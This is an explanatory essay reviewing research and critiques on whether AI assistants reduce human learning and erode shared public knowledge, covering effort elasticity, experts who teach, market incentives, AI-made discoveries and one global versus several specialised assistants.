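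Whether public knowledge collapses may depend on how people react when an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others of Rogers' paradox, in which a population gains nothing in the long run from being able to copy knowledge easily, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox persisted when people had access to AI, but disappeared when they relearned things for themselves after a copied answer failed. A refusal might also lead a determined person with a good library to learn independently, but that is a weak reason to refuse anyone, so the case for safety limits has to rest on the harm they prevent.

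### How strongly people respond

We can't use the model to estimate how likely collapse is, because nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap, and they expect the elasticity to vary a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they will probably keep learning even when an assistant answers well. People who repair radios for fun have no such obligations, though they may enjoy learning. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards make effort less elastic.

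An elasticity above 4 is very high, and there's no direct evidence that people in any field respond this strongly. In the experiments on students, some studied less when they had a chatbot, but the experiments didn't measure how much the payoff from studying had changed. The estimated 25% drop in Stack Overflow posts isn't an elasticity either. Some programmers who stopped posting may have worked just as hard and kept the results to themselves. In the model, that would be a failure of pooling, which calls for a different remedy.

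Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or companies that adopt AI assistants at different times by counting what each contributes to public documentation and repositories. Researchers would also have to check private channels, or they could mistake a move to private chats for a loss of effort. If people used the time they saved to solve harder problems and published the results, the central argument would fail.

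Another of their proposed tests is less useful. They say the model predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where public knowledge has collapsed, because AI depends on that knowledge. This is plausible, and the original paper describes human knowledge as an input to AI, but its equations hold the accuracy of advice fixed, even during a collapse. If advice stayed accurate, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the argument but not against the original.

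They also object that the model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds, so it can't account for new skills that AI creates, such as judging when an assistant is wrong. The objection is fair in principle, but recognising a wrong answer about a circuit or a drug usually takes general knowledge, so that skill may decline along with it.

Similar alarms about new technology have a poor record. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and later critics worried about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi see this record as a reason to be cautious about the latest alarm, but they admit that AI may be different because an assistant can do the reasoning for the reader, while a book stores someone else's.

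### Experts who teach, and markets that reward secrecy

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period, so there are no experienced people who pass on what they know. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this omission changes the result. Anthropologists have proposed that humans evolved to live long past childbearing age partly because grandmothers helped to feed and raise the young. Robbins thinks older experts play a similar role in passing on knowledge. Good AI advice gives a retired engineer little reason to stop answering questions on a forum, because they aren't there to fix their own amplifier.

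Even a small contribution of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose experts add 0.1 to public knowledge each period, a tenth of the original amount, while everyone else contributes nothing. With Σ² still at 0.5, X settles at 0.4, and the chance of a good general judgement is 47%. That is much worse than 68%, but far from collapse. Some of the others would probably start studying again as a result.

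Robbins's argument is strongest for the next couple of decades. If fewer beginners now learn by solving problems without AI, there will be fewer experts in thirty years to replace today's. Experts may also lose interest sooner than Robbins expects. Some experienced Stack Overflow users lost interest when fewer people saw their answers.

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the mechanism but thinks the danger is greater than the model suggests. Companies can sell predictions about individuals and advice tailored to them, but earn much less from checking claims, repeating experiments or explaining things in public. Investors therefore reward the uses of AI that discourage learning. Fetzer wants universities and other public bodies to maintain a shared stock of knowledge that anyone can audit.

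Fetzer gives no figures for the size of this effect. AI companies also have some reason to support public knowledge, since they need new material to train on.

### AI that discovers new things

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of biologists' shared knowledge.

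Evidence against the assumption became much stronger in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone can now build on the correct results, so the assumption is false in mathematics.

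Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period through "synthetic data", which has the same effect as Robbins's experts. If AI adds 0.1 and people add nothing, X settles at 0.4 instead of 0. More accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and public knowledge, but public knowledge can't fall to zero.

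In that reply, the AI's contribution stays the same however good its advice becomes. But the improvements that help an AI diagnose an engineer's bug probably also help it discover things. Kallel and El Louadi propose a version of the economic model in which advice and discoveries improve together. If discoveries grow fast enough to replace the lost human effort, better AI increases public knowledge.

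A second extension in the original paper lets one benefit of AI, its ability to pool what humans have learned, grow with the accuracy of its advice. If pooling grows too slowly, public knowledge still disappears as the advice approaches perfection. With an elasticity of 4, pooling would have to increase about sevenfold for each extra unit of precision in the advice to prevent this.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check the results. The paper distinguishes fields like this from ones where checking is slow or expensive and where AI output may just repeat what is already in the model. Automated laboratories and sensors could collect more evidence in those fields in future, but it would add to public knowledge only if somebody published it.

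A result can also be public without people understanding it. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of computer code. It establishes that the hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can use the result straight away, but a student who wants to know why it is true needs a much shorter explanation.

### One assistant for everything or several specialised ones

Even if people keep learning, AI might combine their knowledge poorly. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this with a companion model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about a question, then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages people's opinions and gives everyone the result. People adjust their opinions in response, and the AI then learns from the adjusted opinions. The researchers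 compare the opinion everyone finally reaches with a simple average of the original evidence.

A large group whose members mostly listen to one another already has too much influence on the final opinion. An AI that updates quickly picks up this bias and feeds it back. If it updates faster than a certain speed, practically no weighting of the groups improves the outcome across all plausible patterns of who listens to whom and who relies on AI, though some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. This resembles model collapse, but the loop runs through people's opinions as well as training data.

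The paper then compares one global AI with several local ones, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of a topic. Suppose one community knows electronics and another knows chemistry. A global AI that gives more weight to the first community improves its answers about electronics but worsens its answers about chemistry. Local AIs avoid this trade-off. They do better than having no AI on every topic, and replacing them with a single global AI makes the answers on at least one topic worse.

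This would favour a chemistry assistant that learns from chemists and an electronics assistant that learns from engineers over a single chatbot for both. But the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The global AI has to use the same weights for every topic, whereas a real chatbot can learn to trust chemists about chemistry and engineers about circuits. The local AIs learn only from well-informed people, so they avoid the problems "by construction", as the paper puts it. Specialised forums and reference sites come fairly close to this, because most of the people who write there know the subject. When a general assistant replaces several of them, its developer has to work out whom to trust on each topic.
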